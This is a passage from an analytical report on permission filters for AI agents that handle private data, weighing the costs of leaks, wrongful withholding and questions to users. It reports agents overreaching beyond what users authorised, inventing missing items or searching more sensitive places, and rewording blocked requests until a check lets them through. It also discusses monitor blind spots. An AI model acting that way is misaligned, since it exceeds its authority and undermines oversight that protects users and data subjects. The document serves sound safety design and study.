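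The second stage can only add misses, because it never checks what the first stage allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A data filter could make the same mistake if a user says "send the clinic what it needs" and the agent attaches the full medical record.

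Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common inappropriate actions are. For a data filter with the error rates from the test on invented leaks and the costs from the running example, the second stage would be worth using only if less than about 9% of transfers were inappropriate. With the miss rates for overreaching actions, the limit would be just under 4%. Most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, so its share of inappropriate actions may well be below both limits.

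When a filter selects items from a mailbox, the share of inappropriate items is usually far too high for a second stage to be worthwhile. If half of 1,000 items are inappropriate to share, the second stage would release about 40 appropriate items, reducing the total loss by roughly 200 units, but it would also leak about 20 more inappropriate ones, adding 1,950 units. Such a filter should therefore keep the strict verdict.

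Between these extremes, a person could decide the cases where the two stages disagree. Suppose 5% of 10,000 transfers are inappropriate. At the rates for invented leaks, the second stage would clear about 790 transfers that the first had blocked, including about 20 leaks. Releasing all of these transfers would cost 1,950 units, and blocking them all would cost about 3,850. Asking a person about each would cost about 790 units plus the cost of any leaks the reviewer missed, so asking is the best choice if the reviewer catches more than about 40% of the leaks. Auto mode instead stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

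Auto mode also lets the agent read files without a check by the two-stage model, because reading changes nothing on the computer. A separate program scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions, but not for private data. Auto mode therefore protects private data only when the agent tries to send it somewhere.

The two-stage model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that text in a file could not manipulate the verdict. If a command uploads "notes.txt" to a website, the model can check the destination but not whether the file contains a shopping list or a relative's diagnosis. A filter for personal data could keep this protection by giving the model trusted labels instead of text, as Privacy Conductor's gate does, but it would also need a limit on what the agent can read.

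## How well do people decide when a filter asks them?

People often approve requests they should refuse. In the studies that measured this, unaided reviewers refused between about 14% and 65% of inappropriate requests. If reviewers refuse only about 14%, a filter with the running example's costs should never ask them. Showing reviewers a classifier's verdict improved their decisions in a small experiment. Asking fewer questions did not help in a direct comparison. Researchers have proposed other remedies but have not tested them.

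### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer a coding agent's permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

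The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Auto mode, the automatic check described in the previous section, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

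People would have added little as a second check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, and they approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands it blocked. If users could override auto mode's blocks and were no more careful than these testers, they would release about 85% of the dangerous commands it had stopped. A warning that auto mode had blocked the command would probably make them more careful.

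In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for single actions, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. The higher rate could also arise because a plan contains many steps. Someone who independently refused 3% of single steps would refuse at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans. People may also reject a harmless plan because they want a different approach.

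### Whether such a reviewer is worth asking

With the losses in the running example, a filter should ask only if the reviewer's catch rate is above 21%. Asking is never the best choice at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, or even at the 17% from early in a session. Asking helps most at the sharing threshold of 4.8%, but even there, asking a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate loses 5.1 units on average, while sharing or withholding the item loses about 4.8.

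This would change if questions took less time to answer. The running example assigns each question 1 unit, which corresponds to about two minutes, and people answer many prompts much faster. At eight seconds per question, the filter should ask even this reviewer about items with a risk between roughly 0.5% and 5.4%, provided the reviewer never refuses to share an appropriate item. The filter would otherwise share nearly all of these items. It should still withhold anything riskier without asking. A reviewer may also answer very quickly only because they aren't reading the questions.

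These calculations only illustrate the rule, because the testers judged commands rather than requests for data. Spotting a dangerous command takes technical knowledge, whereas most people can tell that a clinic has no use for a relative's diagnosis. But the dangerous commands in the study were obvious, and many leaks are harder to recognise. The testers were also not protecting their own files. They saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, while a filter that asks only about doubtful items would show people a higher share of bad requests. The results also favour Anthropic's own product, though the company still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on.

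### Requests for private data

People did better in a study that included requests for data. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action. They refused the 7 overreaching actions 60% of the time, and the 2 of those that involved private data (reading recent bank transactions and private messages) 65% of the time. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

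If people refuse appropriate data requests equally often, asking is the best choice for items with a risk between about 2% and 9%. A reviewer this good would also be worth asking when the two stages of an automatic check disagree. In the previous section's example, asking in that case required a catch rate of about 40%.

Several differences could explain why these participants caught so much more than the coding testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language. More than a third of the actions went too far, which gave people a reason to stay alert. They also answered only 18 questions, at about eight seconds each. But they had no real money or messages at stake. Some may also have been happy for an agent to check their bank account while planning a trip, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

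People are worse at noticing private information inside a finished message. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as an update for colleagues, and then compare it with an agent's draft. The agent's draft always included details that did not belong, such as the sender's money troubles. Nearly half the participants preferred it or liked both drafts equally. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It rose to 38.4% when the researchers counted the agent's draft for everyone who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also counted it for those who liked both equally.

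The survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen a draft. It then listed each private detail, along with the recipient and the people it affected, and asked the participants themselves to judge how harmful sharing it would be. Many had accepted disclosures that they considered harmful once they saw them listed. Only about 28% chose their own, less revealing draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others chose for reasons such as tone.

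When a filter asks the user to approve a message, it should therefore show the doubtful item and its recipient separately. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether showing their list earlier would have changed people's choices, but their results give a good reason to try it.

### Habit, deadlines and approval fatigue

People ignored permission requests long before AI agents existed. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examined whether phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. Egelman (2012), a member of the team, reported that 17% of people in the laboratory looked at the permissions and 42% did not know permissions existed. In an online survey, 17.5% said they looked.

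Later phone research paid more attention to context. Yan cites a 2015 field study by Wijesekera and colleagues as evidence that whether people find an action acceptable can depend on the situation. The phone users in the 2017 study described earlier wanted to refuse most requests, but a list shown once at installation gives people little chance to do so.

AI agents can ask for permission every few seconds. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline,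 planned to approve requests without reading anything and test the result.

These answers are self-reported, and respondents probably overstate how careful they are. Almost half said they read requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups are different, so the gap does not measure how much people exaggerate.

Fatigue can also lead people to turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. A filter that asks too often may therefore end up with a catch rate of zero. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect habit or a deadline, so a filter that learns from them should not treat them as proof of what the user wants.

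About 62% of the practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same about email or other personal information. Yet 98% were more willing to grant a permission if it was read-only. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or changing files, but it still lets the agent obtain private data. A prompt that describes a request as "read-only" could reassure people about damage to their files while they overlook the risk to their privacy.

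### Reviewers who see a classifier's verdict

Government archives have to check documents for sensitive information before releasing them, and a person does something similar when a filter asks about a document. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis had eight people check real UK government documents for personal information and for anything that could damage international relations. The participants knew freedom of information law but were not professional reviewers.

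Each participant reviewed three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. They reviewed one batch without help. For another, they saw the verdicts of a simulated classifier that found three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the 15 others. For the remaining batch, the verdicts were always right. The researchers asked them to highlight the sensitive passages, to discourage them from copying the classifier.

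The table lists these results alongside those of the two studies of agents. The last column uses the costs from the running example to show when asking such a reviewer would be the best choice.

| Reviewers | Inappropriate requests or documents refused | Appropriate ones refused | Ask if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | Not measured | Never ask |
| People asked about private data (Yan) | 65% | 6% | 2.0% to 9.3% |
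| Document reviewers without help (McDonald and colleagues) | 32.5% | 31.7% | Never ask |
| The same, with the imperfect classifier | 57.5% | 20.0% | 3.4% to 6.5% |
| The same, with the perfect classifier | 85.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% to 15% |

The unaided document reviewers show why a filter's owner has to measure both kinds of mistake. Their 32.5% catch rate is above the 21% limit, but they refused harmless documents almost as often as sensitive ones. They did about as well as someone who refused a third of all documents at random, so asking them would have no value.

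The classifier's verdicts helped reviewers a great deal, but the reviewers added little to them. Alone, the imperfect classifier would have caught 60% of the sensitive documents and wrongly refused 20% of the others, almost exactly the same rates as people with its help. With the perfect classifier, people did worse than if they had accepted every verdict. The last two rows of the table therefore probably overstate how much a permission filter would gain by asking, because the filter would already have used the classifier's verdict to estimate the risk, and a reviewer who mostly repeats that verdict gives it little new information.

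The study was small, with 40 decisions about sensitive documents under each condition. One expert's judgement served as the correct answer for each document. In earlier research, experts agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the reviewers' errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

Help also made the reviewers faster. They read 151 words a minute without it, 260 with the imperfect classifier and 244 with the perfect one. A 500-word document would take about 3.3 minutes without help and 1.9 with the imperfect classifier, so the asking cost of 1 unit is about right for a document when reviewers have help but too low when they don't.

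The reviewers also saw the classifier's confidence score. They tended to agree with the classifier more when the score was high, but the differences between individual confidence levels were too small to rule out chance, and the score had no clear effect on their speed or accuracy. The study had eight participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it supports showing users the filter's verdict more than it supports adding a confidence score.

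### Asking fewer questions

Yan compared designs that asked users less often, which should help if people tire of prompts. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and asked the user about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. Participants in this group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything, so removing almost half of the questions brought no improvement. But the whole task took only about two minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to tire. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that fewer questions could help more in a long session, although that experiment did not vary the number of questions.

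A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, answered about 11 prompts each on average, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

For private data, 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked the two excessive requests without blocking anything the task needed. Including requests that their rules decided automatically, the agent read private data in 51% of cases, compared with 35% in the group that decided every request themselves. Yan could not determine why. People may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this. Its prompts and rules also differed in several ways, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against rules in general.

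### Reviewing a plan instead of single steps

Claude Code users have often rejected plans in real use, but no experiment there compared how many dangerous steps people caught when reviewing a plan with how many they caught when answering single prompts. PrivacyFlow's tests cannot provide this comparison for data sharing, because a language model played the user.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a method that asks the user to check an agent's work at a few points. These points are chosen to minimise the expected total time, including the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the steps that followed. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

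The experiment measured time and preference, not whether people caught more leaks. The method also assumes that the agent can redo a step that went wrong. An agent can repeat a hotel search, but it cannot take back a passport number it has sent to the hotel. A filter that groups its questions therefore has to ask them before the agent sends any of the data they concern, even if asking later would save more time.

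### Making consequences visible

An explicit sign of trouble makes people look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily recognised that the code was wrong when an automatic check failed and a comment pointed to the problem, but when faulty code passed the check, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A filter therefore cannot rely on users to report when they are unsure.

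The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 50% of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop may be smaller. If the drop is real, a general warning at the start of a session would do little for a doubtful request an hour later, so the warning should appear with the request itself.

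These results support telling people that something may be wrong, but they do not show that describing the possible harm would have the same effect. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts state whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when it can't. They did not test this proposal, which they based on what practitioners said. A data filter's prompt could state, for example, whether the user could replace the item if it leaked.

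Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel an action, or an option to undo it afterwards, but only for reversible actions. A countdown would be a poor choice for sensitive data, because the data would leak if the user looked away.

### Time to decide

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a fault also takes time, so this does not show that more time would have helped participants who missed the fault. The document reviewers worked both faster and more accurately when they had a classifier's help. None of these studies tested a forced delay before the "approve" button becomes active, which might give people time to think or might only annoy them.

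Knowledge of Python also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For decisions about sharing data, the equivalent is probably knowing the people and organisations involved, so a question about a patient's record should go to someone who knows the case rather than to whoever has used the assistant most.

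Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. A filter's owner could measure the effect of feedback by occasionally showing users a harmless imitation of a bad request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and then telling only half of them whether they had caught it.

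## Who pays for correcting the errors?

Users deal with most of the questions and failed tasks that a permission filter causes. The organisation that runs the filter bears the consequences of leaks that become public, and leaks also harm data subjects, who had no say in the filter. Whoever sets the threshold tends to favour the error that harms others. A good starting rule is that the party that could avoid an error at the least expense should bear the loss, but this does little for data subjects if nobody discovers the leak.

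### Who bears what

| | When the filter leaks | When it wrongly withholds | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Suffers the harm if the data is their own | Redoes the task by hand | Spends time and attention |
| Security staff | Investigate the leak and take some of the blame | Handle complaints and requests for exceptions | Work through alerts |
| Operator (the organisation that runs the filter) | Pays fines and compensation, and loses trust | Loses staff time and some business | Pays for staff who answer |
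| Software maker | May lose customers | May lose customers who find the agent useless | Pays almost nothing |
| Data subject | Suffers the harm, often without knowing the cause | May miss out on help | Usually has no say |

Suppose an item is a relative's diagnosis and, as in the running example, a leak does 100 units of harm and wrongly withholding the item does 5. The user bears 5 of the 100 units from a leak, mostly through an awkward conversation, and the relative bears the other 95. A user who counts only their own losses will share anything with a risk below 50%. That threshold falls to 4.8% if they also count the relative's losses. At a risk of 30%, sharing spares the user 2 units of harm on average and does 28.5 to the relative.

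A security department has the opposite bias. If it bears 60 units when a leak becomes public but only half a unit when a colleague's task fails, its own threshold is about 0.8%.

A software maker has little reason to limit permission prompts, because its users spend the time answering them. A prompt also lets the maker say that the user authorised the transfer. People approve many requests they should refuse, so the prompt may shift the blame to the user without preventing the leak.

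### Users' time is not free

Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are often rational to ignore security advice. Herley compared the time the advice takes with the losses it could prevent. Phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, cost Americans about $60 million a year by Herley's estimate, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. A minimum-wage worker earned that in less than three minutes. If all 180 million adults spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

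Herley argues that the people who write security advice don't count the time users spend following it. Each piece may be useful, but all of it draws on the same limited supply of effort. Banks also reimbursed most victims of fraud, so careful users were largely protecting the banks' money.

The same test applies to a filter's questions. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that everyone takes must use less than a second of each user's time a day to be worthwhile, even if it stops every attack.

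Herley's figures for wages and losses are old, and Herley accepts that much of the advice does some good. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis, so users have more reason to guard against leaks of their own data than against bank fraud. They have less reason to be careful with a relative's data, because they spend the time and the relative gets the benefit.

### Secrecy without a penalty

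Government secrecy shows what can happen when people are punished for only one kind of error. A US official who lets a secret out can lose their job or go to prison, while one who classifies a harmless document seldom suffers for it. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report concluded that agencies' incentives discouraged sharing and that nobody bore the long-term consequences of over-classification. The commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, said that about three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

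President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification told officials not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need, and it allowed penalties for over-classifying as well as for leaks. Yet in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice still found that officials had strong reasons to classify information and almost none to leave it unclassified. They proposed that officials explain their decisions in writing and that auditors check a sample.

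Kean's figure is one reader's impression, and even if it is right, it does not prove that officials are too strict. When leaking is much worse than withholding, many of the items a filter rightly withholds will turn out to be harmless. Officials' incentives are stronger evidence that they are too strict. An official who faces no consequences for withholding has a personal *W* of zero, and so has reason to classify anything that carries any risk. A security department that is held responsible for leaks but not for failed tasks has the same incentive.

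### Letting the agent try again

A designer can also make errors easier to correct, as Claude Code's auto mode does for actions it wrongly blocks. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds one, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

Without retries, even auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem. A task with 200 harmless actions to check would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, any of which could end the task. With retries, the user waits longer and pays for more computing, but has to step in only after repeated blocks. If no user is present, the system ends the process at that point.

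Retrying suits programming because there are often several safe ways to do the same thing, but a clinic that needs an insurance number will not accept a substitute. Cheong and colleagues found that an agent that lacks a required item may invent one or look for it in more sensitive places.

Each retry also gives a leak another chance to get through, and the data subject is harmed if one does. At the 5.7% miss rate from Anthropic's test on invented leaks, three independent attempts would have a 16% chance of producing at least one leak. Real attempts are not independent, because the check will often block the same transfer for the same reason, but an agent that rewords its request each time could come closer to that figure.

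### Opening the record first

Hospitals reduce the harm from withholding records through emergency access, often called "break the glass". A clinician overrides the normal restrictions, gives a reason and sees the record at once. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* explains that the system logs the access automatically and someone reviews it afterwards. The thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues that clinicians need this option because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules. The override shortens a potentially fatal delay to the time it takes to type a reason, but patients give up some privacy and the hospital has to pay for the reviews.

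This arrangement breaks down when staff use it routinely. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Reviewing one access to each of those 50,000 records, at five minutes per review, would take more than 4,000 hours.

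Reviewing access to a record afterwards cannot undo a disclosure. It protects patients mainly by deterring staff, who have a duty of confidentiality and could lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose and can easily produce a plausible reason for access. If an agent needs emergency access, a person should therefore have to request it and answer for it.

### Taking a document back

US courts make some leaks easier to correct. Gronvall and colleagues warn that a party can lose protection for a privileged document by accidentally handing it over. But under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 2008, the party keeps the privilege in federal proceedings if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the accidental disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Once the party gives notice, the recipient must return, set aside or destroy the document, and may not use it until the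 court has settled any dispute. A judge can also order in advance that disclosures in the case will not forfeit the privilege.

Much of the work of correcting the error shifts to the recipient, who has to track down copies of the document. A careless sender still bears some of the burden, because the rule requires senders to take reasonable steps. But the recipient's lawyers may remember what they read, and the rule depends on a judge who can punish a recipient for keeping the document.

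An agent's operator could agree on similar terms with a clinic or a hotel, but could hardly do so with a stranger buying a keyboard. Where such terms work, the filter can be more lenient. If they reduced the harm of a leak from 100 units to 40, the sharing threshold would rise from 4.8% to 11%.

### Making the sender explain

False alarms take less work to correct when data loss prevention (DLP) software lets senders override a block by giving a reason. The sender spends a few seconds typing, and security staff have fewer blocked messages to release. Staff can also see which rules people override most and correct those rules.

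The weakness of asking senders for a reason is that a reason can be sincere and still be wrong. Someone who has chosen the wrong recipient will explain the transfer honestly and send it anyway, and someone in a hurry may type "work" every time. The leak then harms the data subject, while the recorded reason mainly helps the company show that the sender was at fault.

### What the law charges for each error

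US health care law penalises both sharing too much and sharing too little. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers improper disclosure, and the 21st Century Cures Act covers "information blocking". The *Enforcement Alert* from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, defines this as a practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The definition excludes practices required by law and has limited exceptions, such as for protecting privacy.

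The table shows the amounts in *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), which the US health department (HHS) published in January. These amounts still apply because the White House budget office (OMB) ruled out a further increase this year in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The last row comes from Reynolds's *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (2026).

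| Violation | Penalty for each violation |
|---|---|
| HIPAA, and the organisation could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 |
| HIPAA, with reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 |
| HIPAA, through wilful neglect but corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 |
| HIPAA, through wilful neglect and not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 |
| Information blocking by a software developer or health information network | Up to $1,327,209 |
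| Information blocking by a doctor | Lower Medicare pay and public naming |

The official yearly cap on HIPAA penalties for violating the same provision is $2,190,294. But Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) notes that HHS announced much lower caps in 2019, starting at $25,000 a year, before adjusting for inflation, for violations an organisation could not have known about.

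The maximum legal penalty a developer faces for information blocking is about 18 times the maximum for a HIPAA violation, unless the violation involves wilful neglect that goes uncorrected. If a developer considered only these two maximums and thought both penalties equally likely, it would share any record that had less than a 95% chance of being inappropriate to share. Doctors face no fine for withholding, so they have more reason to be strict with the same record.

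Enforcement has favoured strict filters. HIPAA cases regularly lead to payments, such as the one reported in August 2026 in *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach* (Jaeger, 2026). Such cases punish poor security rather than a filter's mistakes, but hospitals learn from them that leaks are expensive. By contrast, the law firm Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* reports that the government's complaint portal had received more than 2,500 submissions by July 2026, most of them naming healthcare providers, but that the government had not publicly penalised any provider.

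This may be changing. The government has been able to fine developers and networks since September 2023 and impose Medicare penalties on providers since mid-2024, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm. In February 2026 it began notifying developers that they had broken its certification rules. Healthcare Dive called this the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since Congress banned information blocking. A developer that loses its certification could also lose customers. But HHS postponed its proposals on information blocking when it completed new certification rules in October (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

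The right decision can also depend on how much time has passed. Federal rules generally require providers to release test results without delay, and some patients learned they had cancer from a phone notification before any doctor had seen the result. Texas and Kentucky responded with laws that hold back certain results, such as scans likely to show cancer, for 72 hours. Reed Smith explains that providers in those states must withhold such a report during the 72 hours and may be breaking the law if they withhold it afterwards. A blanket hold on all reports is not allowed in either period. A filter for these records has to check the type of result, the state and the time, and record its reason for withholding each result.

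EU law mainly penalises sharing. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Companies that break this principle can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They face the same maximum fine for denying people access to their own data, but the regulation has no general penalty for withholding a useful item from someone else.

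Data minimisation is weaker in practice than these fines suggest. According to Kochar and colleagues, this is because companies get users to click through a consent request and define their purposes so broadly, as in "improving services", that almost any data seems necessary. The researchers propose tying minimisation to the task the user has authorised. A booking assistant could then share only the data needed for the booking, whatever purposes its maker had listed.

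### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This rule gives sensible answers for many filter errors. A clinic can remove an unnecessary notes box from its form more easily than thousands of patients can check what their agents write in it. Microsoft was better placed than its customers to find the fault that let Copilot read confidential emails. When a request is vague, the user can most easily clarify it.

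Whether users can also prevent leaks with the least effort depends on how much time they spend answering prompts for each leak prevented. A software maker might argue that they can, since answering one prompt takes about eight seconds. Suppose the agent asks about everything and 1 request in 1,000 is inappropriate. If users refuse 13.6% of the inappropriate requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they spend about 16 hours answering prompts for each leak they prevent, while a leak in the running example is only as bad as losing about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

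If the filter prompts the same users only about items with a 5% risk, they need about 20 minutes to prevent each leak. Whether users can avoid leaks with little effort therefore depends on how well the maker's filter selects the items to prompt them about. That is a good reason to make the maker bear part of the cost, even when the user clicked "approve".

The principle is harder to apply when several agents handle the data. Kochar and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" in such chains, where the later agents may be unable to identify the user. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a more practical test, which asks who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This will often be the operator of the first agent in the chain, because that operator decides what leaves the user's account and which agents receive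 it. Its contracts can also require other operators to compensate it if their agents misuse the data.

### Fairness to data subjects

A rule that minimises total cost can still treat people unfairly, because the person who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may be the victim. A relative could have kept a diagnosis out of an email, and someone hiding from a violent former partner could rent a post-office box. Neither chose the agent or benefits from it, so it would be wrong to make them bear the burden of its mistakes. Under Calabresi's theory, fairness can rule out the cheapest arrangement, since he required a system of accident law both to be just and to reduce costs.

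Making the operator pay protects data subjects only if someone discovers the leak. Suppose one leak in ten is discovered and the operator pays the full 100 units for it. The operator then expects to pay 10 units per leak, so its threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. A penalty of 1,000 units for each discovered leak would restore the original threshold, but people affected by undiscovered leaks would still receive nothing.

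Fines do not compensate victims. HIPAA penalties go to the government, and patients must sue separately for compensation. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes a 2023 attack on Lehigh Valley Health Network, a US hospital group that settled a class action before settling with the regulator in October 2026. EU law gives people a right to compensation, including for non-financial harm, but it exempts purely personal activities. A relative might therefore have no claim under it against a user who let an agent read the family's emails.

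Data subjects could also attach conditions to their data, but earlier attempts show that such conditions need legal force. Kochar and colleagues recount how Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow people around the web, failed because it relied on companies to regulate themselves. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal backing in several US states. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken action against companies that ignored it, and compliance is slowly improving. A relative's request to keep a diagnosis private would probably need similar backing to bind every agent that receives it.

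## How would an organisation choose the settings?

An organisation can sort the items its agent requests into a few tiers, estimate the costs and risks for each tier, and then share, withhold or ask, whichever has the lowest estimated cost. In the invented case below, the settings for routine and highly sensitive items would stay the same even if the estimates were far off. Whether to ask about the items in between depends on guesses, so the organisation has to check samples of what the filter shares and withholds, and revise its settings.

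### A personnel department's assistant

Suppose a personnel department has an assistant that answers managers' questions, fills in forms and writes to payroll and insurance companies. The assistant requests 1,000 items a day. All the numbers here are assumptions. Losses are measured in minutes of staff time, and each question to a person takes one minute. Rating a leak as a loss of 5,000 minutes means the department would give up about 83 hours of work to prevent it.

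| Tier | Items a day | Risk that sharing is inappropriate | *L* | *W* | Loss if all shared | Loss if all withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as job titles | 800 | 1% | 20 | 2 | 160 | 1,584 |
| Personal, such as home addresses | 180 | 15% | 200 | 5 | 5,400 | 765 |
| Highly sensitive, such as sick notes | 20 | 50% | 5,000 | 20 | 50,000 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 55,560 | 2,549 |

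The loss from sharing everything is 55,560 minutes a day, and 20 items account for 90% of it. The loss from withholding everything is 2,549 minutes a day, mostly because managers cannot get job titles and office phone numbers. Sharing only the routine items reduces the loss to 1,125 minutes a day.

The department could also ask staff to decide on the personal items, which would take 180 minutes. If staff caught 95% of the 27 inappropriate requests, the remaining leaks would account for 270 of the day's total, which would fall to 810. But asking staff gives a lower total than withholding only if they catch more than 89%, and none of the groups in the studies described earlier did that well. At the 65% that Yan measured for private data, the total would rise to 2,430. The department should therefore begin by withholding personal items.

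Asking makes even less sense in the other two tiers. Questions about routine items would take 800 minutes to prevent at most 160 minutes of harm. For highly sensitive items, reviewers would have to catch more than 99.6% of the inappropriate requests for asking to be worthwhile.

A reviewer may catch fewer inappropriate requests when asked more questions, because reviewing 180 a day takes three hours. Suppose one person catches 95% of inappropriate requests in the first 50 questions and 80% after that. Asking about all 180 items would bring the total to 1,395, which is worse than not asking. Asking about 50 and withholding the other 130 would bring it to about 1,038.

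### Which settings depend on a guess

With *L* and *W* as assumed, the department should share routine items unless their risk is above 9.1%, nine times the estimate. If the risk estimate is right, the harm from leaking a routine item would have to equal almost 200 minutes, rather than the assumed 20, before withholding became the better choice. The decision to withhold highly sensitive items is even more stable, because it holds as long as a leak is worse than a withheld item.

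Withholding also beats sharing for personal items unless *L* falls below about 28 or *W* rises above about 35. Whether to ask is much less certain. The table shows how high the catch rate must be for asking about personal items to beat withholding them, assuming reviewers never refuse an appropriate request.

| Leak cost | *W* = 2.5 | *W* = 5 | *W* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 100 | 92.5% | 78% | 50% |
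| *L* = 200 | 96% | 89% | 75% |
| *L* = 400 | 98% | 95% | 87.5% |

Halving one estimate and doubling the other raises the required catch rate from 50% to 98%. The department could easily be wrong by that much, because it has to express an employee's distress over a leaked salary in minutes of staff time.

A setting based on an average can also be wrong for emergencies. If a paramedic needs to know about an employee's allergies, *W* is far above 20, but such requests are too rare to change the setting for the whole tier. Emergency requests need their own tier, with a person on call to decide.

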